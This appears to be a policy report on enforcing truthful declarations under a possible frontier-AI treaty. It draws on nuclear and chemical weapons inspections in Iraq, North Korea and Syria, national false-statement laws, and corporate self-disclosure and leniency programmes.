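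After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to declare its nuclear programme and let inspectors go anywhere. Its first declarations left out the enrichment work. In June, inspectors photographed a convoy of lorries carrying enrichment equipment away from a site they were trying to enter, and Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in July. In 1995, after a senior official defected, it also admitted to a crash plan to make a bomb from reactor fuel that the IAEA had been inspecting. Iraq had declared that fuel correctly but had left out much of its nuclear activity.

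The IAEA's Board responded with the Model Additional Protocol, which it approved in May 1997. A state that accepts the protocol has to declare much more than nuclear material:

- research on enrichment and reprocessing, even if it uses no nuclear material;
- uranium mines, and factories that make parts for centrifuges and other sensitive equipment;
- exports of such equipment, and imports when the agency asks about them;
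- every building on a nuclear site, and the state's nuclear plans for the next ten years.

Inspectors can check these items for contradictions. A state that makes centrifuge parts but declares no enrichment plant, for example, would need to explain what the parts are for. This suggests that an AI treaty could require states to declare chip purchases, power contracts and data centres under construction, as well as training runs.

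The protocol also gives inspectors wider access. They can normally visit any place on a declared nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can take environmental samples, such as dust wiped from walls, at other locations they choose. The state may shield commercial or military secrets, but it must still let inspectors resolve their questions.

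These visits are routine, whereas a special inspection amounts to a public accusation. Blix had first asked North Korea for an informal visit because he thought it would be "less dramatic". If an AI inspectorate often visited undeclared sites, including those of states that nobody suspected, it could ask for access without causing a crisis.

The protocol is voluntary. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but North Korea never did. It has led states to correct their declarations, including South Korea in 2004.

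### Syria's declaration of 2013

In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a rebel-held suburb of Damascus. Under threat of American air strikes, President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that September. It declared about 1,000 tonnes of the most dangerous category of chemicals, 290 tonnes of less dangerous ones and about 1,230 empty munitions. Ships took the chemicals away in 2014 for destruction abroad. The OPCW eventually verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared.

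What Syria declared was largely correct, but it left out a great deal. In 2014, the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to resolve the gaps, and Syria began to amend its declaration. One early amendment added a facility for making ricin, a poison extracted from castor beans. Samples revealed other discrepancies. For example, Syria had declared that one plant was never used, but by late 2020 the team had concluded that it had been used to produce nerve agents or load them into weapons.

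Repeated amendments are hard to interpret because they might come from an honest government that lost records in a civil war or a dishonest one that admits only what inspectors have already found. An authority can distinguish the two by checking whether the amendments include anything the inspectors did not already know. In the earlier example, where a developer reported twelve of 212 benchmark results, a developer that added each missing result only after an inspector found its log would look more like the dishonest government.

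The assessment team opened 26 issues and had resolved only seven by 2026. In July 2020, after OPCW investigators had attributed three chemical attacks in March 2017 to the Syrian air force, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind those attacks and its remaining chemical weapons, and to resolve the open issues. Syria did none of these things. In April 2021, the member states suspended Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the organisation.

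Syria did not become more cooperative. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) recounts that the OPCW proposed a round of talks in Damascus for that May, and that Syria did not reply until August, when it suggested October. Syria then refused a visa to a member of the OPCW team who had visited many times. These delays had almost no consequences for Syria, because it had already lost its vote. A licence applicant under a hold like the FDA's would lose by delaying.

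### What inspectors have found since December 2024

Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successor let the inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that may have been involved in chemical weapons work, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (May 2026). Its teams had visited more than 20 locations and thought that at least four might have to be declared. If the same proportion held for all 100, about 20 might have to be declared. This is a rough guess, because inspectors presumably visited the most suspicious or most accessible places first.

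Some of the evidence had survived. Samples from rotting, buried barrels contained traces of chemical warfare agents. The new government also handed over boxes of documents, including one batch of more than 7,500 pages. But 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a location near Aleppo, which the Syrian army was investigating.

In May 2026, inspectors searching undeclared locations found dozens of chemical munitions, along with chemicals and equipment. Some were of a type used in the Ghouta attack, as Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported. In June, Syria amended its declaration again, adding a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage facilities, according to a briefing transcribed in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026).

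The OPCW verified the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs in August, its first such verification in Syria since 2014. In early November, its team found what it believes is equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, according to a Syrian state news agency report (Ibrahim (2026), *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). Later that month, Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification (Shatta (2026), *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*).

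Russia, Assad's ally, told the Security Council in September that the OPCW's staff had politicised the open issues and dragged them out for more than ten years. The munitions found in May make that hard to believe, because they showed that the inspectors were right to suspect undeclared weapons. The full amount is still unknown. The UN's disarmament chief said at the same meeting that the remaining issues may involve large quantities of chemical agents and munitions.

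The OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights in July 2026. As of May, Syria had not completed any of the three measures it was given in 2020. The original decision required Syria to complete all three first, but in November 2025 the member states let the Council take account of progress. The FDA is stricter with drug companies under its Application Integrity Policy. The OPCW's leniency is defensible because a new government was exposing its predecessor's lie. An AI developer that had only replaced its chief executive would have a weaker claim to the same treatment.

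### What a false declaration costs a state

States have been punished lightly for false declarations compared with Volkswagen and Ranbaxy. Syria lost its vote in one organisation for about five years, and the United States offered North Korea two power reactors. Iraq suffered far more, with years of sanctions and forced inspections, but it had invaded a neighbour and lost a war before anyone exposed its programme.

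The IAEA and the OPCW can act without proving that a state meant to deceive them, as the NRC could against VEPCO, so intent explains little of the gap. But they cannot collect a fine, seize property or punish the officials who wrote a false declaration. Prosecution depends mainly on each state's own criminal law. A state can also leave a treaty, as North Korea did, whereas a company remains bound by the law of the country where it operates.

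The consequences of exposure can also fall on people who had no part in the lie. The OPCW holds Syria to the same obligations whichever government is in power, so Assad's successors have to find and destroy weapons that his officials hid. A company that buys another firm along with its legal problems is in a similar position. The rule is sensible because otherwise a state or a company could escape its obligations by changing its leaders.

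A state that secretly trained a frontier model in its own laboratory would probably face the weaker treatment. A private developer in the same state could also face the national regulator, if the regulator was independent of the government that wanted the model.

### Physical traces and their AI counterparts

North Korea could not change the isotopes in its samples after inspectors took them. Chemical weapons also leave residues, and production plants and munitions are hard to hide completely. Training a model leaves no such residue, and an operator can delete the weights and logs and use the same chips to run a lawful service the next day. The counterparts below are therefore inferences, and no inspectorate has used them to check a state's declaration of AI training.

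| Evidence in weapons inspections | Possible counterpart in AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and waste that should match | Declared compute, chip-hours and electricity that should match | The same chips also serve users |
| Americium that dates a separation | Fingerprints of checkpoints, sent to the inspectorate as training proceeds | The operator may not send any for a secret run |
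| Waste stores visible from above | Power lines and cooling equipment visible from above | Lawful data centres look the same |
| Residues in soil and on walls | Chips, sales records, and leftover logs or checkpoints | The operator can erase files and move chips |

Electricity use would allow a test similar to the one with the two gloves. The run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations in the earlier example used 87,000 H100 chips for 100 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the run uses about 290 gigawatt-hours. If a state used that much electricity but declared only a single run of 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations on those chips, the declared run would explain only about 73 gigawatt-hours. The other 217 might have gone to serving users or forecasting the weather, so the gap wouldn't prove the declaration false, but it would be a reason to ask for records, as the isotope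 ratios were in 1992.

Stored checkpoints could make the test more precise. Inspectors could take two successive checkpoints, repeat the declared training between them and see whether they get nearly the same result. Repeating one-thousandth of the run in the example would take 3 × 10²³ operations, which an international body with its own chips could manage. But inspectors would need the training data, and small numerical differences between machines would complicate the comparison.

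Dates would be harder to verify. Radioactive decay dated North Korea's plutonium without the country's cooperation, but anyone can change the date on a computer file. To establish dates, an AI inspectorate would have to require operators to send it a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint on the day they save it. An operator could not then invent a training history without contradicting the fingerprints it had already sent.

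### Exposure without enforcement

Critics of declaration regimes can fairly object that better inspections deter little if governments don't punish the false declarations they expose. IAEA inspectors noticed discrepancies in North Korea's plutonium declaration within months of arriving, but the country still built a bomb. The Security Council had threatened Syria with measures if it failed to comply, but in 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over its use of chemical weapons.

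Exposure still had some benefit in both cases. The dispute over 90 grams of plutonium led to a freeze on plutonium production at Yongbyon that lasted about eight years, although North Korea was compensated for it. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals because it had declared them, and the assessment team's list of open issues gave inspectors a starting point when a cooperative government took over. But neither result shows that the prospect of exposure deterred anyone from lying.

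A treaty can also make enforcement harder to block. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, any of several governments could bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not block the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, though Russia and China disputed its validity. An AI treaty could similarly suspend a state's training approvals automatically if the state refuses an inspection, and require a vote to restore them.

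Suspending a state's approval matters only if the state needs something that other members can withhold, such as advanced chips. Most states import these chips and would lose a great deal. The threat would be much weaker against the United States, whose companies design most of the best chips, and would weaken against China as its own production improved.

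## National criminal law behind international declarations

The OPCW can suspend a member state's voting rights, as it did with Syria, but it cannot charge a chemical company that gave its government a false figure. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore obliges its members to make violations by people and companies punishable under their own laws. A treaty on frontier AI would probably have to do the same, because companies would supply most of the figures that governments declare.

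### What Article VII requires

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to make it a crime for people and companies to do what the Convention forbids states to do, such as making nerve agents. The law must also cover the state's citizens abroad. Each state must set up a national authority to deal with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and must report the laws it has passed. Members also promise each other legal assistance, as India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention explains in *Information About the Convention*.

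Article VII does not specify an offence of lying to the national authority. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) lists the minimum that national law should contain. This includes a sanction for "non-compliance" in reporting trade in controlled chemicals, but each state decides what a prosecutor must prove and how severe the sanction is. The same false figure can therefore be a serious crime in one member state and a minor one in another.

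### One factory's false figure

Suppose an English factory makes thiodiglycol, which is used to make some inks and also mustard gas. The chemical is on Schedule 2, the Chemical Weapons Convention's list of chemicals that have some industrial uses but could also be used in weapons. The factory made 40 tonnes in 2024 but declares only 25, because it secretly sold the other 15.

The declaration begins with an official notice under section 22 of the UK Parliament's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, which lets the Secretary of State require anyone to supply information that the government needs for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Britain's national authority, an office in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). A factory that knowingly gives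 a false figure in its reply commits an offence. Its directors and managers are also guilty if they agreed to the offence, knowingly ignored it or let it happen through neglect. Section 22 covers only knowing falsehoods, so a factory that copied the figure from an old spreadsheet without caring whether it was right commits no offence under that section.

The national authority combines the factory's figure with others and must send the result to the OPCW within 90 days of the end of the year. It sent the declaration for 2024 on 18 March 2025. In the example, the United Kingdom has made an incorrect declaration, though none of its officials knew it was incorrect. Section 22 applies only to someone who received a notice, so prosecutors would need another law even to charge an official who deliberately changed the number.

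OPCW inspectors may later compare the declaration with the factory's stocks and records. From 2023 to 2025, they carried out about one inspection in Britain for every seven Schedule 2 declarations. The Act has no separate offence of lying to an inspector, but a manager who does so might be guilty of obstruction, which carries only a fine.

If records are missing, the inspectors may be unable to establish what happened to a site's chemicals. In 2006, one of the five British Schedule 2 sites they visited could not account conclusively for its chemicals, according to the UK government's *Annual Report on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act 1996* (2007). Nobody suspected that the chemicals had gone into weapons, and the government responded by reminding companies of their responsibilities.

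An English prosecutor also needs the Secretary of State's consent to charge the factory. That minister's department sent the false declaration to the OPCW, so the minister could block a case that would embarrass the government.

### How the offences differ

Britain's nuclear law is stricter. The *Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000*, which supports the country's Additional Protocol with the IAEA, covers false statements made recklessly as well as knowingly, and expressly covers statements to IAEA inspectors. According to the *Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000 Explanatory Notes*, the Act applies even to information a company volunteered.

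Singapore's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 2000* also covers recklessness and adds omissions that make a document misleading. However, the offence applies only to documents prepared under the part of the Act on information and records. Licence applications come under a different part, so a false application would apparently have to be prosecuted under another law. The British chemical weapons law covers both kinds of document.

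The US provisions that punish failures to report on chemicals contain no special offence for a false declaration. The U.S. Code penalises a company that wilfully fails to keep required records or submit a required report. *Part 719*, the enforcement rules of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, sets out the same penalties. Prosecutors can charge a false report under 18 U.S.C. § 1001, a general law against deceiving the federal government.

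| Law | What it covers | State of mind | Maximum prison term | Conduct abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Chemical Weapons Act | False or misleading licence applications and replies to notices | Knowledge | Two years | Offence not extended abroad |
| UK Nuclear Safeguards Act | Materially false or misleading information, including to IAEA inspectors | Knowledge or recklessness | Two years | No provision |
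| US chemical weapons law | Failure to report or keep records | Wilful failure | One year | No provision in the reporting offence |
| 18 U.S.C. § 1001 | Materially false statements to the federal government, and concealment by a trick or scheme | Knowing and wilful | Five years in most cases | Courts have applied it to some statements made abroad |
| Singapore's Act | Materially false or misleading reports and records, including by omission | Knowledge or recklessness | Two years | Offence not extended abroad |

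A factory that carelessly copied an old number into its declaration could be guilty of an offence in Singapore but probably not in Britain or the United States. A developer that carelessly understated its compute could benefit from the same difference between national laws, so an AI treaty should specify the minimum state of mind required for the offence.

These laws also punish silence less severely than lying. In Britain, a company that ignores a notice risks only a fine, but if it knowingly gives a false answer, those responsible risk two years in prison. In Singapore, the maximum prison sentence is six months for not answering and two years for a false answer. In the United States, it is one year for not reporting and normally five for a false statement. A company with something to hide may therefore do better to file nothing. A licence applicant can't do this, since it must file to get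 a licence, but a developer hiding a run that requires a licence can. An AI law should punish a deliberate failure to apply at least as severely as a false application.

The British and Singaporean laws apply to citizens abroad for the most serious offences, such as using a chemical weapon, but their false-statement offences do not extend abroad in the same way. If a British manager typed the factory's false figure in Spain, a court might still treat the statement as made in Britain because the national authority received it there. That argument would fail if she sent the Spanish authority a false figure about a Spanish plant, and Spain would have to bring any prosecution.

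### How many states have the laws

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. By the OPCW's count, 130 of its 193 members had laws covering all the minimum measures on 31 July 2025, 36 had laws covering some of them, and 27 had passed none or had not reported any. The number with full coverage was 107 in 2013, so it has grown by about two a year. At that pace, the remaining 63 states would need more than 30 years to reach full coverage.

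The count also relies on governments' own reports. Only 9 of the 27 states without reported laws answered the OPCW's latest request for information. Some governments reported fewer measures than in earlier years, which the OPCW attributes partly to poor record-keeping. The OPCW can check some answers because 159 states have sent it the text of at least some of their laws.

A law that meets the minimum may not be enough to run a declaration system. States with declarable chemical plants need further rules, and 118 states report complete provisions giving inspectors access to such plants. Many of the others may have no plants to inspect. For AI, likewise, the states that matter most are those with large data centres or developers, so an AI treaty could start with complete laws in a few countries.

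UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, extended some of these duties to countries outside the weapons treaties. It requires every UN member to prohibit non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and to control related materials. Governments report their laws to a committee of the Council. Australia's report lists an offence of supplying certain services that may assist a weapons programme, with a maximum sentence of eight years in prison. It also lists rules on crimes committed abroad.

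The resolution does not create a general offence of making false declarations. It also defines a non-state actor as someone not acting under a state's lawful authority. An AI resolution with that definition would not cover a developer whose government had approved its secret training run.

Small states can save time by adapting existing texts. The OPCW's *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010) offers sample clauses, though it describes them as illustrations rather than model provisions. The Commonwealth has published a commentary on Australia's law, which covers false statements to inspectors and to the national authority. But a state that copies a clause still needs staff who can recognise when a declared tonnage is false. CBW Events, writing about the biological weapons treaty, notes that some states lack parliamentary time to pass laws and others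 lack the resources to enforce them.

### What the counts leave out

The OPCW's totals measure legislation but don't show how often prosecutors use it. The British reports for 2006 and 2025 describe declarations, inspections and licences but give no figures for prosecutions or fines. This omission could mean that companies report honestly, that inspectors miss false figures, or that officials settle problems by letter.

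In the best-known American prosecution under the Convention's implementing law, Carol Anne Bond was convicted for putting irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and door knob of a woman who was having an affair with Bond's husband. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2014 because Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover such a local crime. The case shows that prosecutors were willing to use the law against an individual, but it did not involve declarations, so it does not show how they would treat a company that falsified a declaration to its own government.

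An AI treaty should require each state to publish how many false declarations it suspected, how many it investigated and what happened in each case. If a country had thousands of declarations and no investigations, other governments could then ask how it had checked them.

### A government that does not want to prosecute

No AI treaty has such rules yet, so we can only infer their effects on developers from chemical and nuclear law. The hardest case is a government that wants the model a domestic developer is building. Britain's consent rule would let such a government stop a prosecution without saying that the declaration was true. Administrative penalties under the American chemical weapons law raise a similar problem, because the BIS rules leave the formal decision to start proceedings to the Secretary of State.

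If the government allowed only one in four provable cases to go ahead, the break-even fine in the earlier example of a false forecast would rise from $2.5 billion to $10 billion.

A treaty could require that the final decision to prosecute be made by a prosecutor who does not answer to the ministry in charge of AI. It could also require a state to try a suspect or extradite them to another member that will. These rules would help if an embarrassed official wanted to block a prosecution, but less if a government were determined to protect the suspect, because it could bring a weak case and lose. Some states also refuse to extradite their own citizens, as the Volkswagen prosecutions showed.

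A state-owned applicant is even harder to punish, because its government controls both the defendant and the prosecutor. Singapore's law expressly binds the government, a provision worth copying so that a ministry cannot claim the duty to report applies only to private firms. An AI treaty could also require every state laboratory to name a civilian executive who is personally responsible for its application, although an executive who lied on a minister's orders would have little reason to fear prosecution in that country's courts.

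### Applying through a lenient country

A developer could set up a subsidiary in a country with weak laws, rent a data centre there and have the subsidiary submit the false declaration. Article VII alone would not solve this problem, because its rule on conduct abroad covers individual citizens, not companies, and concerns activities the Convention prohibits. The U.S. Code lets the government serve court papers on defendants abroad in civil cases under the chemical weapons law, but a foreign company may ignore an American court order unless it has assets or business in the United States.

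The treaty could require the parent company to also sign the application and make it liable in its home country for false statements. To stop the parent from relocating as well, the duty could extend to whoever supplies the chips or controls the finished weights. Several countries might then have jurisdiction over the same false declaration. Without a rule on which prosecutes first, the developer could face repeated trials, and each authority might wait for another to collect the evidence.

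Trade restrictions offer another way to deal with lenient countries. The BIS rules generally bar American companies from importing Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals from countries outside the Convention, and a wilful violation carries up to ten years in prison. AI treaty members could refuse to export advanced chips to any country without an adequate false-statement law, though this would work only against countries that still needed to import chips.

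### Evidence that inspectors must keep secret

An inspector may discover a false compute figure by examining training code that would be very valuable to competitors. Companies and governments will resist inspections if that material can be disclosed in open court. But if inspectors are never allowed to share it, a national prosecutor could know that a declaration was false and have no evidence to present at trial.

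The British chemical weapons law makes disclosing confidential business information a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, but allows disclosure for criminal investigations and trials. American law also lets agencies use such information in enforcement cases, while protecting its secrecy as far as practicable without damaging the case. Under the U.S. Code, an American official who wrongly leaks it faces up to five years in prison, compared with one year for company staff who wilfully withhold a report.

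These exceptions help only when the prosecutor can obtain the evidence. Britain gives OPCW inspectors much of the immunity that diplomats have, so a court cannot compel them to testify unless the OPCW waives that immunity. The authorities also cannot access their samples. An international AI inspector might know that a training log was false but be unable to say so in court.

The inspectorate could tell the national authority which log to look for without handing over its own copy. National investigators could then get a warrant and collect the log directly from the developer. In case the developer deletes it first, inspectors could leave a sealed copy with a court when they inspect the site. A judge could let the defence examine the code in a closed hearing, which would protect trade secrets better than an open trial but would still depend on a court that the applicant's government did not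 control.

### A common offence and suspension without a trial

A model offence could combine the better parts of existing laws. It would cover anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives a national authority, the international body or its inspectors materially false or misleading information about a frontier AI licence. It would include omissions from required answers, apply whether or not an official had asked for the information, and cover a state's citizens and companies abroad. Five years in prison, the usual maximum under section 1001, would be a reasonable ceiling for lies, with lower penalties for recklessness.

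A shared definition would also make mutual legal assistance easier, in which one state asks another to question witnesses or seize records for a criminal case. Many states help only if the conduct is also a crime under their own law, so a gap in one country's statute can block an investigation in another. Requests can take months, during which a developer could finish training. The treaty should let a state order that logs be preserved immediately while it considers the full request.

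The international body could suspend a licence without waiting for these prosecutions, if the treaty gave it that power. It would have to show that the declaration was materially false, but not that a particular executive knew it was. The developer should get a prompt hearing, since an inspector can misread a log and a rival state might supply false intelligence. Member states would still have to enforce the suspension by cutting off chips, cloud services or access to their markets.

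Suspension would not affect a developer that had never applied for a licence. The main legal threat to a secret run would still be the criminal law of the country where the chips were, or of the country whose citizens were running them.

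## Correcting a false statement: self-disclosure, leniency and whistleblowers

Suppose a developer's compliance officer finds out that the compute figure in its licence application is false. If telling the authority means losing the licence and paying the full fine, the company may be better off keeping quiet, and it may then have to mislead inspectors to hide the false figure. Some Volkswagen employees were still deleting files when the company was about to admit its cheating.

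Self-disclosure programmes offer a lower penalty to a company that reports its own violation before the authority finds it. The FDA's corrective plans begin only after the agency has found the violation.

### What a confession should cost

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) set out the standard theory of how large the reduction should be. Suppose the penalty for a violation is 100 and the chance of detection is 20 percent. A violator who stays silent expects to pay 20 on average. If the penalty for those who confess is 19, confessing is cheaper.

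This barely weakens deterrence. Before the offer, only people who stood to gain more than 20 would commit the violation. With the offer, people who stand to gain between 19 and 20 will commit it too, and the authority can shrink that group by charging 19.9. In general, a violator confesses if the reduced penalty *r* is less than the chance of detection *p* multiplied by the full penalty *F*:

*r* < *p* × *F*

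Kaplow and Shavell identify two benefits of self-reporting. The authority saves the cost of detecting violators who confess, and those violators pay a known penalty instead of risking a much larger one. For a licensing body, a more valuable benefit would be the chance to learn that a model is more dangerous than declared while there is still time to demand better safeguards.

The result assumes that the authority knows the chance of detection and that it is similar for everyone. In the earlier examples, the chance of detection was 80 percent for a fictitious data centre and 5 percent for an insincere forecast. A price of 19 would attract a confession about the data centre, but the forecaster would confess only if the price were below 5, so the authority would have to charge least for the lies that are hardest to detect.

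The authority also has to keep looking for violators who stay silent. If it cuts inspections because so many companies are confessing, the chance of detection falls, and so does the expected penalty for staying silent. The calculation assumes that a confession has no other costs. If lawsuits and lost customers cost a confessing company 10, the authority can charge it no more than about 10. A company with assets of only 50 can't pay a penalty of 100, so silence costs it 10 on average instead of 20.

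Finally, leniency cannot make up for a penalty that was too low. In the earlier example, a false forecast brought a head start worth $500 million, the fine was $1 billion and the chance of a penalty was 20 percent. The company would confess if the reduced fine were less than $200 million, the expected fine if it stayed silent, but it would still be more than $300 million ahead.

The authority could instead demand the whole $500 million back from a company that confesses. But the company would then stay silent, because a 20 percent chance of paying the fine and losing the gain would cost it only $300 million on average. It would confess only if the fine were more than $2 billion or the chance of a penalty rose above a third.

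### Four programmes

The US Environmental Protection Agency has offered reduced penalties under its Audit Policy since 1995. The EPA divides civil penalties into an amount for the severity of the violation and an amount that recovers what the company gained by breaking the law. A company that meets nine conditions avoids the whole severity-based amount. If it meets all of them except systematic discovery (finding the violation through an audit or a compliance system), the EPA reduces that amount by 75 percent. The agency normally still recovers the company's gain but waives that amount when it is insignificant, according to Kelley Drye's *Trump Administration's EPA Audit Policy* (2025).

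The company has 21 days to report. According to EHS Daily Advisor, the period starts when any officer, director, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for suspecting a violation. If a licensing body used this rule, an engineer's knowledge would start the period even if the chief executive knew nothing. The deadline was originally 10 days. The agency extended it in 2000 after 53 of the first 274 disclosures arrived late, and about half of the late ones met every other condition, according to FindLaw's *Environmental Law News Bulletin*.

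Some violations do not qualify, including those that caused serious actual harm or broke the terms of a court order, according to National Law Review. Violations that a company finds through legally required monitoring also do not qualify. An AI authority should think carefully before copying this last exclusion. If it made most capability tests compulsory, a developer that learned from one of those tests that its forecast was false would get no credit for reporting it.

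The Justice Department's cartel programme is more generous, but only one company in each cartel can qualify. A cartel is a group of competitors that secretly agree on prices or divide up customers. The first member to report it and cooperate escapes criminal charges and fines, and so do its employees who admit their part and help investigators. The others can still cooperate, but they can only seek a smaller sentence. Since 2022, the first company has also had to report promptly after discovering the conduct.

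The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, including those on AI chips, lets an exporter file a short initial notice and follow it with a full account within 180 days. In an ordinary case, disclosure limits the starting point for the penalty to half the value of the transaction. Since 2024, the bureau's rules have also treated a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as a reason for a heavier penalty.

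On 10 March 2026, the Justice Department announced a single policy for all its other corporate criminal cases. The department will normally decline to prosecute a company that reports its misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, though the company must give up its profits from the crime. The company must report promptly and before the department has learned of the misconduct independently, as Cooley's *DOJ Announces New Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) explains. Prosecutors can still charge a company whose misconduct was pervasive or egregious, or that has offended before (Davis Polk's *DOJ Announces Self-Disclosure Policy for All Criminal Cases*).

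A company that reports in good faith but does not meet the definition, for example because it reported too late, is a "near miss". It gets 50 to 75 percent off its fine, whereas the 2025 version of the policy gave a fixed 75 percent, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). Companies that never reported but cooperate later can get up to 50 percent off, according to Jones Day's *DOJ Announces New Corporate Enforcement Policy With Broader Reach* (2026).

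| Programme | Main conditions | Deadline | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA Audit Policy | Voluntary discovery, correction, no recent repeat, no serious harm | 21 days to report; 60 days to correct | 100% or 75% off the severity-based penalty; gains normally recovered |
| Cartel leniency | First member to report; admission, cooperation and restitution | Promptly, and before the other members | No criminal charge or fine |
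| Export controls | Report before the government learns of the violation | Full account within 180 days of the first notice | Starting penalty at most half the transaction value in ordinary cases |
| Justice Department corporate policy | Report before the department learns of the misconduct; cooperation and repair | Promptly | Normally no prosecution; 50–75% off for near misses |

By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, a 50 percent discount attracts only companies that think their chance of being caught is above 50 percent, and a 75 percent discount attracts only those that think it is above 25 percent. A developer with a well-hidden false forecast would ignore both. An offer not to prosecute is more attractive, if giving up the profits does not cost more than staying silent.

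The Justice Department's corporate policy applies only to companies, as A&O Shearman's *US DOJ Releases New Uniform Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) points out. An executive who approves a confession may therefore be giving prosecutors the evidence to charge her. If she had signed the licence application, she would have a strong personal reason to vote against disclosure even when it was best for the company. The cartel programme avoids this conflict by protecting employees who cooperate. A licensing body could also protect staff who reveal a false statement, but not the person who planned it, and could leave the decision to disclose to directors who had not signed the application.

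A licensing law would also have to make these programmes compatible with any duty to volunteer urgent safety information. Twenty-one days is too long to wait if a training run has become much larger than declared. A developer could report the changed fact within two working days, as nuclear licence holders must, and later send a full account of how the falsehood arose, as exporters do.

### The race to confess

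A cartel member has to worry about the other members as well as the authority. Suppose a company faces a penalty of 100 and a 5 percent chance that investigators will find the cartel unaided. If nobody confesses, its expected penalty is 5. But if the company thinks there is a 40 percent chance that another member will confess first, its expected penalty for staying silent is 43 (40 from the risk of a confession, plus 3 from the 5 percent chance of detection in the remaining 60 percent of cases). It will then want to confess before the others do, and they can make the same calculation about it.

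This fear is why the Justice Department gives full leniency only to the first company. If every member could get the same deal at any time, none would have to hurry. The programme also makes cartels harder to form, because anyone joining one has to trust people who will have a standing reward for betraying it.

A developer that files a false application alone has no such rival. It faces only the 5 percent chance of detection, so it would have a financial reason to confess only if the fine for confessing were no more than 5. There would be a race to report first if several parties had taken part in the deception, for example if a cloud company had helped to disguise a training run or an outside evaluator had agreed to leave out bad results. A licensing law could offer full leniency to whichever of them reported first.

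The authority can encourage a company and its employees to compete to report first by making employees a separate offer. According to Angelucci and Han, who model corporate crime as a problem between a firm and its staff, reporting schemes for companies often shield the employees involved as well, while schemes for employees are rare and don't treat the company's own punishment consistently. If a company's confession protects everyone, an engineer who took part can wait for her employer to act. If only the first to report gets leniency, she and her employer each have a reason to hurry. Managers may respond, however, by telling fewer people the truth.

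### Do these programmes work?

Researchers cannot count undiscovered cartels, so Nathan Miller studied how the number of discoveries changed over time. His *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) covers all the US cartel cases brought over about 20 years, before and after the Justice Department strengthened its leniency programme in August 1993. If stronger leniency makes cartels easier to detect, discoveries should jump after the change. If it also deters new cartels, discoveries should later fall below their old level because there are fewer cartels left to find. The data showed both changes. Miller estimated from his model that the stronger programme raised the detection rate by 62 percent and cut the rate of cartel formation by 59 percent.

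Those percentages depend on the model's assumptions about how cartels form and break up, and other things changed in the 1990s too, including the size of fines. *The Effects of Global Leniency Programs on Margins and Mergers* (Dong, Massa and Žaldokas, 2019) has a better basis for comparison because 63 countries adopted leniency laws at different times. Profit margins fell after countries adopted the laws, as one would expect if fewer companies were fixing prices. Mergers also increased, perhaps because some companies that could no longer collude merged lawfully instead. Developers might likewise stop making false statements to an AI authority and move to structures its form does not cover.

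Evidence from environmental law fits a lone applicant better, since a factory usually breaks pollution rules by itself. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) compared American facilities that reported violations under the EPA's Audit Policy with similar ones that did not. After disclosing, the facilities complied better with the rules and improved their environmental performance. Regulators also inspected them less, which seems reasonable given these results. But a company that had already decided to clean up might both disclose and improve, so disclosure may not have caused all the improvement.

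*Coerced Confessions* (2008), an earlier study by the same two researchers, found that facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently been inspected or faced other enforcement. This supports the assumption that confessions depend on a credible threat of detection. A licensing body that offered leniency but had few inspectors would probably receive few confessions.

Companies may also choose to disclose the violations that matter least. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that violations disclosed under the Audit Policy were typically more minor than those the agency found itself, and that many concerned reporting or record-keeping. An authority should therefore judge a programme by how serious the disclosed violations are compared with those its own inspectors find, not by the number of disclosures.

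### South Korea's disclosure in 2004

States face the same decision when they have left something out of a declaration. In August 2004, South Korea told the IAEA about nuclear experiments that it should have declared years earlier. In 2000, scientists at a government institute had used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium, in one case to 77 percent uranium-235. Other scientists had separated less than a gram of plutonium in 1982. South Korea had also produced roughly 150 kilograms of uranium metal in the 1980s without declaring it. The government said the scientists had done the enrichment and plutonium work without its knowledge.

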